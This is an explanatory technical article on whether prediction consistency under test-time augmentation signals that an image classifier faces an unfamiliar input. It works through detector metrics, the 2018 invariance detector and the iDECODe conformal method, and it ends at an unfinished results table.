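# Test-time augmentation consistency as a signal that a network does not recognise an input

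## What prediction consistency measures and how detectors are scored

Test-time augmentation means running the same trained neural network on several altered copies of one input. For a photograph, the copies might be its mirror image, a tighter crop, a blurred version and a version with a little noise added. Engineers often average the network's answers, because the average can be slightly more accurate than the answer on the original alone. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026), a study of networks that classify microscope images of tissue, reports a gain of only 0.30 percentage points for eight times the computation.

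The network's predictions on the copies can also be compared. If a slight blur changes a prediction from cat to fox, the prediction looks fragile, and several research groups have taken such fragility as a sign that the picture is unlike anything in the network's training data. The nine cases below, from 2018 to 2026, use or test that idea. They involve four tasks that are easy to confuse: detecting unfamiliar inputs, detecting mistakes on familiar inputs, detecting inputs that an attacker has tampered with, and raising accuracy by averaging.

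### From an image to a label

An image classifier works from a fixed list of classes. For each image it outputs one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, the probability of that class is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A toy network with only the classes cat, fox and dog might produce the logits 3.1, 0.4 and 0 for a photograph. Their exponentials are about 22.2, 1.5 and 1. Dividing each by the sum, 24.7, gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. The label is cat, the confidence (the highest probability) is 0.90, and the margin (the gap between the two highest logits) is 2.7.

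The probabilities always add up to 1 over the list, so "none of these" is not a possible answer. Softmax also keeps only the differences between logits, so subtracting 10 from each, which gives −6.9, −9.6 and −10, leaves the probabilities unchanged. Three very low logits might have been a sign that the photograph shows no cat, fox or dog, but the probabilities don't preserve that information.

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, give an example of a network classifying a photograph of rocks as a baseball. They found that only a small fraction of images of unknown things get low probabilities for every class, and concluded that a confidence threshold rejects uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that a classifier of handwritten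 digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

Hendrycks and Gimpel nevertheless found confidence useful for ranking images. A single value can be badly misleading, but wrong predictions and unfamiliar images tend to get lower values than correct predictions on familiar images. Confidence on the unaltered image, called maximum softmax probability (MSP), became the standard baseline. It takes one run of the network, while a consistency score with five augmented copies takes six, so consistency is only worth computing if it beats confidence or adds something to it.

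### What counts as unfamiliar

An input is in-distribution if it is of the kind the network was trained on, and out-of-distribution if it is of another kind, such as a class absent from training. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for detectors, defines this precisely. One source of images is out-of-distribution relative to another if, for any share below 100%, some region of possible images contains that share of the first source and practically none of the second. The paper's example is a photograph of a car relative to a collection of animal images.

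People may call an image "unfamiliar" because it shows a new class or because it was made under new conditions. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the appearance of new classes semantic shift, as when a user uploads a selfie to a food classifier. Covariate shift is a change in conditions, such as the style or setting of the pictures, while the classes stay the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. A bicycle is a new category for a system with no bicycle class. Images taken at night may contain only familiar categories, though the system should be expected to do worse on them. Most work on novelty detection, the task of telling out-of-distribution inputs from in-distribution ones, concerns new classes. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a blurry dog as in-distribution,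 since "dog" is still the right answer.

A consistency detector changes an image's conditions slightly, for example by adding blur or noise, to learn about its class. If conditions and class are independent, we need evidence that the network's response to these changes is informative about class.

Unfamiliar classes also differ in how far they are from the training classes. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues classed CIFAR-100 as near, since its images show other objects but come from the same original source. They classed handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far. For ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with 1,000 classes, similarity of meaning was too unclear a guide, so they sorted the test sets by how difficult these were for existing detectors.

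### The operations

An operation is one way of altering an input. Flips and quarter-turns only rearrange pixels, so the computer never has to estimate in-between pixel values. For that reason, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which deals with networks that label an image pixel by pixel, uses only these. Cropping cuts away the edges and enlarges the rest; *TriScore* (2026), a detector, pairs a flip with a crop that keeps the central 90% of the picture. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, sharpening exaggerates the differences between them, noise adds a small random amount to each, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. *Test-Time Augmentation for Tabular-to-Image Classifiers under Distribution Shifts* (2026) tries twenty-five recipes, including one that blends an image with a transformed copy of itself.

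The strength of a perturbation matters as much as its type. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) uses mild settings: a rotation of two degrees, a 10% increase in brightness or contrast, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a light 3×3-pixel blur, and JPEG compression at quality 75.

Testing for prediction consistency assumes that a person would give the altered copy the same label as the original. This is a safe assumption for a mirrored photo of a cat, but a handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so a change in the network's prediction would be correct.

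### Five copies, three images

Suppose the toy network processes three images and five copies of each. The numbers are invented. The network labels all three unaltered images "cat", with a confidence of 0.90 for images A and B and 0.97 for image C. Image A is a clear photograph of a cat, and image C is a street sign.

| Copy | A: cat | B: cat | B: fox | B: dog | Label of B | C: cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
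| Mirrored | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | cat | 0.97 |
| Cropped | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | cat | 0.97 |
| Blurred | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | fox | 0.97 |
| Sharpened | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | cat | 0.97 |
| Noisy | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 | dog | 0.97 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 | | 0.97 |

A detector needs a single score per image. The simplest score is agreement, the share of altered copies that get the same label as the original. Agreement is 5/5 for A, 3/5 for B and 5/5 for C.

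Agreement ignores everything except the winning class. The cropped copy of B is still classified as a cat, so it counts as perfectly stable, although the probability of fox has jumped from 0.06 to 0.35. *TriScore* criticises label counts for this reason and compares the whole set of probabilities instead. A standard measure for this is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_k p_k \ln(p_k/q_k)$, where $p$ holds the probabilities for the original and $q$ those for the copy. It is zero when the two sets are identical and increases as they become more different. If the unaltered B has probabilities 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the cropped copy scores 0.443 − 0.106 − 0.037 = 0.30 and the blurred copy 0.96. The average over the five copies is 0.49 for B, close to zero for A, and zero for C.

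To compute mean confidence over copies, one averages each class's probability across the copies and then takes the highest average, which gives 0.90 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.97 for C. Averaging B's five winning probabilities instead, whatever class they belong to, would give 0.60, because the fox and dog answers would count as support for the prediction. Kalita and Singh point out a similar problem with one of their own scores, the average change in the highest probability, which stays near zero when a prediction jumps from one class to another at the same confidence.

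Mean confidence reflects how confident the network is as well as how stable its predictions are. An image that got 0.50 for cat, 0.30 for fox and 0.20 for dog on every copy would have the same mean as B, with an agreement of 5/5. A low mean alone therefore does not prove that the predictions varied between copies.

A and B tie at 0.90 in confidence on the original images, and only the copies reveal that the prediction for B is unstable. The example is constructed to produce this result, and how often real images behave this way is an empirical question. The copies don't show why the prediction for B is unstable. The five rows would look the same whether B was a cat half hidden behind a fence at dusk, which is a familiar class in an ambiguous picture, or a red panda, which is not on the list of classes.

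*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) defines a truly ambiguous input as one that has a non-zero probability of belonging to more than one class, even for an ideal expert. In the paper's medical example, an ultrasound image that shows an implant may be unfamiliar to a cancer detector, and a doctor can label it and add it to the training set. An ultrasound image that contains too little information is ambiguous, and the detector should output a probability. Because these cases need different responses, it matters whether unfamiliarity or ambiguity made the predictions unstable.

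In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) describe the same distinction in statistical terms. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity and remains however much data one collects, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data and shrinks as more is added. They trained networks on handwritten digits, some deliberately ambiguous, and then tested them on pictures of clothing. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability spreads over the classes, was high for the ambiguous digits. For the clothing, it ranged from low to high depending on which of several networks trained on the same data was used.

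Image C is more worrying. The network labels every copy of the street sign a cat with 0.97 confidence, so the sign looks at least as safe as the real cat on confidence, agreement, divergence and mean confidence. This can happen because a classifier learns only what separates its own classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a cat-and-dog classifier that may confidently label an airplane as one of the two if the airplane happens to have features that tell cats from dogs. If pointed corners are such a feature, the network could label every copy of the sign a cat, because the sign still has pointed corners after a flip, a crop and a light blur.

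The margin, the gap between the top two logits, helps explain the stability, because a label changes only if an operation moves the logits far enough to close that gap. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* found two ways that labels stay stable. Its tissue classifiers kept the same label on 97% of flipped and rotated copies because their margins were wide, even though the copies were as spread out in the networks' internal representation as they were in general-purpose networks. Another network kept its labels stable by mapping all the copies to nearly the same internal point. High agreement may therefore mean only that the image is far from any boundary between classes, which can also be true of an image the network was not trained to recognise, such as a street sign.

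### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers judge a detector by how well its score separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the probability that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Suppose three familiar images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.4. The familiar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

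A deployed system needs a threshold, which AUROC does not take into account. FPR95 is the share of out-of-distribution images that pass when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. A detector can do well on AUROC and badly on FPR95. For example, it might score eighteen of twenty in-distribution images above 0.9 and the other two at 0.5 and 0.3, while scoring ten out-of-distribution images between 0.6 and 0.8. The in-distribution image scores higher in 180 of the 200 possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.90. But accepting nineteen of the twenty in-distribution images requires lowering the threshold to 0.5, which also lets in all ten out-of-distribution images, so FPR95 is 100%.

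A detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still have a poor FPR95. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) report an AUROC of 0.82 and an FPR95 of 95% for the confidence baseline on a network trained on CIFAR-100, with images of pure noise as the unfamiliar group. Li and colleagues report an average FPR95 above 60% for confidence and related scores on networks trained on ImageNet. Papers also differ in which group they call positive. Liang and colleagues use the term for in-distribution images, while Zhang and colleagues use it for out-of-distribution images, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar images that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

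Neither number depends on how rare unfamiliar images are. If ten images in 10,000 are unfamiliar and the threshold accepts 95% of the rest, the detector raises about 500 false alarms. Even if it catches all ten, only about one alarm in fifty is correct.

An AUROC is also hard to interpret without knowing which two groups it compares. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) lists earlier results for plain confidence as low as 0.73 and as high as 0.99. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, confidence on ImageNet reaches 0.76 against near classes and 0.85 against far ones. On CIFAR-100 it reaches 0.80 against near classes and 0.78 against far ones, so far classes are not always easier to detect.

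### Why detecting errors is a different test

Error detection also uses AUROC, but it compares correct predictions with wrong ones, all on in-distribution images. Hendrycks and Gimpel ran both tests with the same confidence score. On handwritten digits, the AUROC was 0.97 for separating correct from wrong predictions, but only 0.85 for separating digits from printed letters. On CIFAR-10, the two results were close, at 0.93 for detecting errors and 0.95 for detecting photographs of scenes.

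Error detection and novelty detection can score the same decision on image B differently. If B is a cat at dusk, the label is right and the detector should accept it under both tests. If B is a dog, the label is wrong, so the detector should reject it under error detection but accept it under novelty detection, because dog is a class the network was trained on. If B is a red panda, the detector should reject it under novelty detection, and the error test excludes it. Agreement is 3/5 in each case, and rejecting B on that evidence can count as a success or a false alarm depending on the test.

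Making a network better at detecting foreign inputs can make it worse at detecting its own mistakes. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks trained on CIFAR-100, one in the ordinary way and one with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another. CutMix slightly raised accuracy and made handwritten digits easier to detect as foreign, but it made confidence worse at picking out the network's own mistakes. Weiss and colleagues also found a trade-off when they compared sixteen monitoring methods. The methods best at catching ambiguous images did worse on out-of-distribution and attacked images, and vice versa.

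Li, Sha and colleagues therefore use one score and threshold to decide whether the input is familiar, and another score and threshold to decide whether to trust the label. Using a specialised novelty score alongside confidence gave clear gains when the unfamiliar images were far from the training classes, but only marginal gains when they were near.

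## Flipped, blurred and greyscale photographs: the 2018 invariance detector

Bahat and Shakhnarovich gave an early, clear statement of the idea in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018). They show pairs of photographs that a classifier labels with the same confidence, one correctly and the other wrongly. When they altered the photographs in several ways, the classifier's probabilities stayed fairly steady for the correctly labelled one but fluctuated for the other. In one pair, the confidence on both originals was close to 1, so a confidence threshold would have accepted the mistake.

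A few chosen pictures are weak evidence, so they built a detector based on this observation and measured its performance. They mainly wanted to detect the network's errors, and then applied the detector to unfamiliar images. The evidence that it detects errors is much stronger than the evidence that it detects unfamiliar images.

They wanted operations that could happen in ordinary photography and that leave the content of the picture alone, and they settled on five:

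- a horizontal flip, since the world is largely symmetric from left to right
- a horizontal blur of 3 pixels
- conversion to greyscale, which replaces the three colour values of each pixel with 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue
- a contrast increase by a factor of 1.3
- gamma correction, which raises each pixel value to the power 0.85. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, this lifts a mid-grey from 0.50 to about 0.55 and leaves pure black and pure white unchanged.

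*TriScore* warns that flips are unsafe for classes that involve orientation, digits or readable text. Most of the 2018 experiments avoid that problem because they use classifiers trained on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes: airplane, bird, car, cat, deer, dog, horse, monkey, ship and truck.

### Thresholding the divergence

The simplest version of the detector measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the network's output probabilities for an image and for one altered copy. Suppose a two-class classifier outputs (0.9, 0.1) for a photograph and (0.6, 0.4) for its mirror image. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), which is 0.365 − 0.139, or about 0.23.

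The divergence depends on the order of the two outputs. If the original gave (0.6, 0.4) and the mirror image (0.9, 0.1), it would be 0.31. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each output with the average of the two, here (0.75, 0.25), and averaging the results, which gives 0.06 in either order. *TriScore* uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Bahat and Shakhnarovich also tried it, along with squared distance, and found that the choice made little difference.

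The detector rejects a prediction when the divergence between the network's outputs for the original and altered images reaches a threshold. On an STL-10 classifier with about 72% accuracy, the flip divergence detected errors with an AUROC of 0.809, against 0.807 for confidence. Contrast (0.798), blur (0.797) and gamma correction (0.787) did slightly worse than confidence, and greyscale did much worse (0.708). Using a single altered copy doubled the computation and improved the AUROC by at most 0.002.

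Divergence can also miss uncertainty that confidence detects. If a network gives an image 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog, and does the same for every transformed copy, the divergence is zero even though the network's highest confidence is only 0.5. Since the two scores fail on different images, combining them could work better than using either alone.

### The sorted-logit detector

To combine them, Bahat and Shakhnarovich trained a second, much smaller network to predict whether the classifier had made a mistake. Its input is a list of logits, which they prepared as in the following example. Suppose the earlier toy classifier, with the classes cat, fox and dog, gives logits of 3.1, 0.4 and 0 for the original photograph and 0.5, 1.4 and 0 for the blurred copy.

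1. Sort the original's logits from highest to lowest. The order here is cat, fox, dog.
2. Put the logits of every copy in that same order. The blurred copy becomes (0.5, 1.4, 0). If one sorted it by its own values instead, it would become (1.4, 0.5, 0), and the switch from cat to fox would disappear from the data.
3. Keep only the first few logits of each version. With two, the original is (3.1, 0.4) and the blurred copy (0.5, 1.4).
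4. Join the pieces into one list, here (3.1, 0.4, 0.5, 1.4).

The list contains the original's margin and its changes under each operation, but not the name of the class. Photographs with different labels produce the same list if their numbers follow the same pattern, so the small network learns one general pattern for mistakes instead of one per class. Discarding the class names improved results in most cases, even though some classes are surely harder than others. Logits also worked consistently better than probabilities, which fits the point that softmax discards the logits' overall level.

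The detector keeps five logits per version for STL-10, ten for CIFAR-100 and twenty for ImageNet. For STL-10, the original and its five copies therefore give 30 numbers. The small network has two hidden layers of 70 units each. It was trained on images the classifier was not trained on, each marked "correct" or "error". The classifier's own training images would have been a poor choice, because a classifier is more confident and makes fewer mistakes on them.

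The detector needs nothing from the classifier except its outputs, so an engineer can add it to a finished network without retraining.

### Results on errors

The table gives the AUROC for error detection on the same STL-10 classifier. In the last column, the small network gets the logits of the original and of the copies named in the row.

| Altered copies | Divergence threshold | Learned detector |
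|---|---|---|
| None | (confidence: 0.807) | 0.813 |
| Flip | 0.809 | 0.834 |
| Gamma correction | 0.787 | 0.821 |
| Contrast | 0.798 | 0.824 |
| Blur | 0.797 | 0.825 |
| Greyscale | 0.708 | 0.822 |
| All five | | 0.846 |

The row without copies is the most useful control in the paper, because a trained detector could beat confidence merely by using several logits instead of one number. That accounts for a gain of 0.006 here, and the copies add another 0.033. The copies also complement each other, since the divergences under different operations often correlate weakly and all five copies together beat any single one.

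Greyscale is the worst operation with a fixed threshold but an ordinary one with a learned detector. This is probably because many correct predictions depend on colour, so removing it shifts the probabilities for good and bad predictions alike. Unlike a fixed threshold, a trained network can allow for this by learning how much shift is normal.

Another way to measure the gain is to rank predictions from safest to riskiest and compute accuracy on only the safest share. Averaged over all possible sizes of that share, accuracy was 88.8% when predictions were ranked by confidence and 90.5% when they were ranked by the learned detector's score.

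The improvement held across several classifiers. Bahat and Shakhnarovich took their STL-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers from *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers* (Mandelbaum and Weinshall, 2017), which used three versions for each dataset. The first is ordinary. The second has an added training objective that pulls images of the same class together in the network's internal representation. The third was trained partly on images with small, deliberately misleading changes, a method called adversarial training. Mandelbaum and Weinshall's own score checks whether the training images nearest to the input in that representation carry the predicted label. It works well only with a specially trained classifier. On STL-10 it reached 0.786 with the ordinary classifier, worse than confidence, and 0.866 with the adversarially trained one, while the learned detector reached 0.846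 and 0.868. On the three CIFAR-100 classifiers, the learned detector beat confidence by about 0.03 each time.

The copies helped less on ImageNet. With a classifier that was 81% accurate, Bahat and Shakhnarovich's learned detector scored 0.866 without the copies and 0.875 with them. Confidence scored 0.842 on the same classifier, according to *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019), a follow-up mainly about attacked images. So about three quarters of the improvement over confidence came from training a detector on the original image's logits, and about a quarter from running the classifier five more times.

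Flips carry information here even though Mandelbaum and Weinshall had included flipped photographs in the STL-10 training data. Bahat and colleagues explain that such training rewards the right label on each version separately and doesn't force the network to give both versions the same probabilities. They compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with flips and one without, and could reject errors about equally well on both.

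### House numbers as unfamiliar images

The novelty detection test mixed STL-10 photographs in equal numbers with images from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. No STL-10 class fits a house number, so any label the network gives one is wrong. The test compared the network's confidence with two versions of the detector, one trained only on STL-10 photographs and one also trained on foreign images from CIFAR-100.

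| Score (AUROC, SVHN as the novel set) | Ordinary classifier | Same-class objective | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.818 | 0.798 | 0.745 |
| Detector trained on STL-10 only | 0.825 | 0.847 | 0.902 |
| Detector also trained on CIFAR-100 | 0.898 | 0.889 | 0.914 |

With the ordinary classifier, the detector is barely better than confidence unless it is trained with examples of unfamiliar images. The reverse experiment, with CIFAR-100 as the novel set and SVHN as the source of unfamiliar examples, gave a similar pattern. Confidence scored 0.802, the detector scored 0.818, and the detector trained with unfamiliar examples scored 0.860.

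Bahat and Shakhnarovich trained their detector on one foreign dataset and tested it on another, then swapped the two. This was good practice, because a detector trained and tested on the same foreign dataset can look excellent even if it has only learned to recognise that dataset, as Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) showed in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. They proposed tuning on one foreign dataset and testing on another, and ran more than 10,000 such experiments across hundreds of combinations of datasets. Existing methods, including a confidence threshold, did little better than guessing on larger, more realistic images. Swapping two datasets is a much smaller test of whether a detector generalises.

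The gain from foreign examples is also little evidence about stability. The confidence score was not trained on foreign examples, and the paper includes no detector trained on foreign images without altered copies. A small network might separate house numbers from animals and vehicles using the original logits alone, and the published results don't rule that out.

### Counting mistakes as novel

In all the novelty tests, Bahat and Shakhnarovich counted a misclassified STL-10 photograph as novel. If the classifier calls a cat a dog, rejecting the photograph counts as a correct detection. The researchers describe this as an operational choice, and it makes sense for a deployed system, which should reject that prediction whether or not it was trained on cats. But it makes the AUROC hard to interpret as a measure of how well the detector identifies unfamiliar inputs.

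The effect is possible to estimate. Out of 1,000 test images, 500 are house numbers. The ordinary classifier labels 359 of the STL-10 photographs correctly and 141 wrongly, so the "novel" group has 641 images, and 22% of them are familiar things with the wrong label. The AUROC against a mixed group is the weighted average of the AUROCs against its parts. For confidence, the error test gave 0.806, so if $a$ is the AUROC against house numbers alone,

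$$0.78\,a + 0.22 \times 0.806 = 0.818$$

and $a$ is about 0.82. For the detector trained only on STL-10, the error test gave 0.846 and the mixed result was 0.825, which again puts $a$ at about 0.82. If the error results carry over to this mixture, the two scores were equally good at telling house numbers from correctly labelled photographs, and the detector's small lead came from catching mistakes on familiar ones.

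The same calculation can't explain the gain on the adversarially trained classifier, where the detector scored 0.902 against 0.745 for confidence without any foreign examples. But the 0.745 is doubtful, because Mandelbaum and Weinshall reported 0.860 for confidence with their adversarially trained STL-10 classifier and SVHN as the novel set. They counted every STL-10 photograph as familiar, including misclassified ones, but that rule would raise 0.745 to only about 0.81 even if every misclassified photograph had scored higher than every house number. Some other difference between the two experiments must have lowered the baseline, so the true gain may be much smaller than 0.157.

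Researchers disagree about how to treat misclassified familiar images. Hendrycks and Gimpel counted them as in-distribution, which is the usual rule. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) objects that this penalises a detector for giving a low score to a photograph the classifier got wrong. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues share the objection, but they think that requiring the detector to catch such images would dilute a test meant to be about new classes, so they leave them out. That seems the best option for judging whether instability is a sign of unfamiliarity, because the test then compares only correctly labelled familiar images with unfamiliar ones. Leaving them out also tends to favour the simple baseline, the classifier's confidence. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution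 Detection* found that confidence performed about as well as newer methods once misclassified images no longer influenced the result. Confidence was also the best method overall in the large comparison by Jaeger and colleagues, which covered errors as well as new classes.

### Classes held out of training

House numbers look nothing like animals and vehicles. A harder and more realistic case is an unfamiliar class in the same kind of photograph, such as a monkey shown to a classifier trained only on other animals. To simulate this, Bahat and Shakhnarovich removed two of the ten STL-10 classes and trained a classifier on the remaining eight.

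The detector still needed training examples from unfamiliar classes, but the two removed classes had to be kept for the test. The researchers therefore held out pairs of classes from the remaining eight. For each of the 28 possible pairs, they trained a helper classifier on the other six classes and recorded its logits on photographs from all eight. They trained the detector on all these logits, then applied it to the eight-class classifier, with the two removed classes included in the test. This transfer is possible because the logits are sorted and truncated, so the detector gets the same number of logits in the same kind of order whether the classifier has six classes or eight.

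The experiment covered ten pairs of removed classes. The average AUROC was 0.715 for confidence, 0.716 for the detector without copies, and 0.762 for the detector with copies. The copies improved the detector's AUROC for all ten pairs. The hardest pair was ship and truck, where the detector with copies reached only 0.691, perhaps because airplanes and cars remained among the familiar classes.

This is the best evidence in the paper that altered copies help detect new classes, since the detector without copies had the same training examples and gained nothing. But the paper counts misclassified familiar photographs as novel, which matters even more here because the classifiers were right on only 57.4% of familiar photographs on average. If the test images are spread evenly over the ten classes, 1,000 of them include 200 from the removed classes and about 341 familiar ones with the wrong label,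 so nearly two thirds of the "novel" group is familiar.

The paper doesn't give separate results for familiar mistakes and new classes, so the average gain of 0.046 from the copies doesn't show how much they helped with each. If the copies raised the AUROC for familiar mistakes by 0.033, as they did in the STL-10 error test, they raised it by about 0.07 for new classes, which would be a substantial success. If they raised it by 0.073 for familiar mistakes, they didn't change it for new classes. These classifiers were weaker than the one in the error test, so there is no strong reason to expect the same gain on familiar mistakes.

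Low accuracy also limits the error-detection results. Mandelbaum and Weinshall trained their STL-10 classifiers on photographs reduced from 96×96 to 32×32 pixels, and the classifiers for the held-out classes also used the smaller size. The copies may help more when a classifier makes many mistakes. Their smaller contribution on ImageNet fits this, but the CIFAR-100 results don't. The ordinary classifier was right only 58.8% of the time on CIFAR-100, yet the copies added 0.016, half as much as on STL-10. With STL-10 classifiers that were about 95 to 97% accurate, Kalita and Singh measured an error-detection AUROC of 0.950 for confidence and 0.918 for their own consistency score, a fixed formula rather than a trained detector.

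## A detector with a bounded false-alarm rate: iDECODe

An engineer who deploys a consistency score has to choose a threshold, but can't tell from the score alone how many familiar images that threshold will reject. *iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) combines a consistency score with a calibration procedure that limits the false-alarm rate. The score measures how far a network departs from behaviour it learned on familiar inputs.

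### Equivariance

A function is equivariant to an operation if we know how its output changes when we apply the operation to its input. Suppose a network draws an outline around the cat in a photograph. If we mirror the photograph, the outline should come out mirrored too. In symbols,

$$f(g(x)) = g'(f(x))$$

where $g$ alters the input and $g'$ is the matching change in the output. Invariance is the special case in which $g'$ does nothing: the label "cat" should stay "cat" in the mirrored photograph. The 2018 detector of Bahat and Shakhnarovich looked only for departures from invariance.

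Engineers can build equivariance into a network's architecture, for example by applying the same filters at every position, and it then holds mathematically for every input. They can also train the network to be equivariant on altered copies of its training images, but this does not guarantee equivariance on inputs unlike those images. Kaur and colleagues rely on learned equivariance, which should hold for familiar inputs and may break for others. Built-in equivariance would give no such signal, because it would hold for unfamiliar inputs too.

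Other experiments support this premise, with qualifications. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that training on shifted copies made networks less sensitive to shifts mainly for images prepared in the same way as the training images. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes two networks, one trained on rotated handwritten digits and one on rotated pictures of clothing. Each network's outputs varied less under rotation for the kind of picture it was trained on, but this stability carried over to the other kind better in one network than in the other. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) finds that learned invariance "mildly generalizes" to unfamiliar data. Such generalization weakens the signal a detector relies on.

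In *GEPC*, Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) explain that training constrains a network only where training data are plentiful, so elsewhere equivariance can fail by any amount. They used this idea to build a detector for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Their explanation shows only that equivariance can fail on unfamiliar inputs, so experiments are needed to find out whether it usually does.

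### Predicting which transformation was applied

The image version of iDECODe builds on *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations* (Golan and El-Yaniv, 2018). Golan and El-Yaniv took images of a single class, such as dogs, and altered each in 72 ways by combining flips, shifts and rotations. They then trained a network to recognise which alteration had produced each copy. To do this, the network has to learn what an upright, centred dog looks like, which should help less with a truck. A simple version of their score for a new image is the average probability that the network gives to the correct alteration across all 72 copies.

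The iDECODe experiments used each CIFAR-10 class in turn as the familiar one and the other nine as unfamiliar. The average AUROC was 0.860, against 0.648 for the best earlier method in the comparison. Blur, sharpening and gamma correction made the results worse, perhaps because they can destroy features the network needs.

An experiment with handwritten digits shows how the method can fail. When 8 was the familiar digit, 3 the unfamiliar one and a mirror flip the only alteration, the AUROC was 0.646. A mirrored 8 still looks like an 8, so the network can't learn to recognise the flip even on familiar images. The AUROC rose to 0.957 when the two digits swapped roles, and to 0.919 when 8 was the familiar digit but the alteration was a seven-pixel shift.

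For photographs, Kaur and colleagues trained a network to compare an original with an altered copy and estimate the alteration. In their main experiments, the alteration combined a change of scale by up to 20%, a random number of quarter-turns and small shifts of the four corners. The score is the squared error of the estimate. They treat this task as a special kind of equivariance in which the correct output depends only on the alteration, not the picture.

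This score doesn't compare class labels across copies, and it needs a specially trained network. For sound recordings, the paper uses a score much closer to a measure of agreement, the squared distance between an ordinary classifier's outputs for the original and for an altered copy. The Kullback-Leibler divergence did relatively poorly. The researchers suggest that it misses unfamiliar inputs when the classifier spreads its probabilities evenly across classes on every copy, but squared distance between probabilities would miss those too.

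### From a score to a p-value

The calibration procedure, conformal anomaly detection, works with any score that is higher for stranger inputs.

1. Split the familiar data into a training set and a calibration set. For CIFAR-10, Kaur and colleagues trained on 45,000 images and set aside 5,000. The network must not train on the calibration images, since networks do better on images they have trained on.
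2. Compute the score of every calibration image.
3. Compute the score of the new image, and count the calibration scores that are at least as high.
4. Add one to that count, and divide by the number of calibration images plus one. The result is the p-value.
5. Flag the image as unfamiliar if the p-value is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.05.

Suppose there are 99 calibration scores and 3 of them are at least as high as the score of the new image. Then

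$$p = \frac{3+1}{99+1} = 0.04$$

and the detector flags the image at a threshold of 0.05.

If the new image is familiar, it is another draw from the same source as the 99 calibration images, so its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. If no scores tie, its p-value is therefore equally likely to be 0.01, 0.02 or any other step up to 1.00. Only four of these values are below 0.05, so the chance of a false alarm is 4%. Some versions of the procedure, including the one in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026), also flag a p-value of exactly 0.05, which makes the chance 5%.

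The argument assumes only exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration images and the new image wouldn't change their joint probability. It holds however good or bad the score is.

The number of calibration inputs limits how strict the threshold can be. With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For ten inputs that is 1/11, or about 0.09, so a detector with a threshold of 0.05 would never flag anything. The audio experiments used 75 calibration recordings per test, which makes the smallest p-value about 0.013.

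### One transformation or five

An unfamiliar image may by chance behave like a familiar one under a single alteration. If that happened 60% of the time and the alterations were independent, the image would behave that way under all five alterations tested only about 8% of the time. Real alterations of one image aren't independent, so testing several should help less than this.

iDECODe draws several alterations at random, adds up their scores and computes one p-value from the total. It has to treat the calibration images in the same way, with fresh random alterations for each, or the totals wouldn't be comparable. Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *CODiT*, an extension to video and other time series, instead compute one p-value per alteration and combine them with Fisher's method. That method assumes independent p-values, which is doubtful when they all come from the same clip. Adding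 the scores first avoids the problem.

The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set. LSUN and Places365 are collections of scene photographs.

| Unfamiliar images | Confidence | One alteration | Five | Twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
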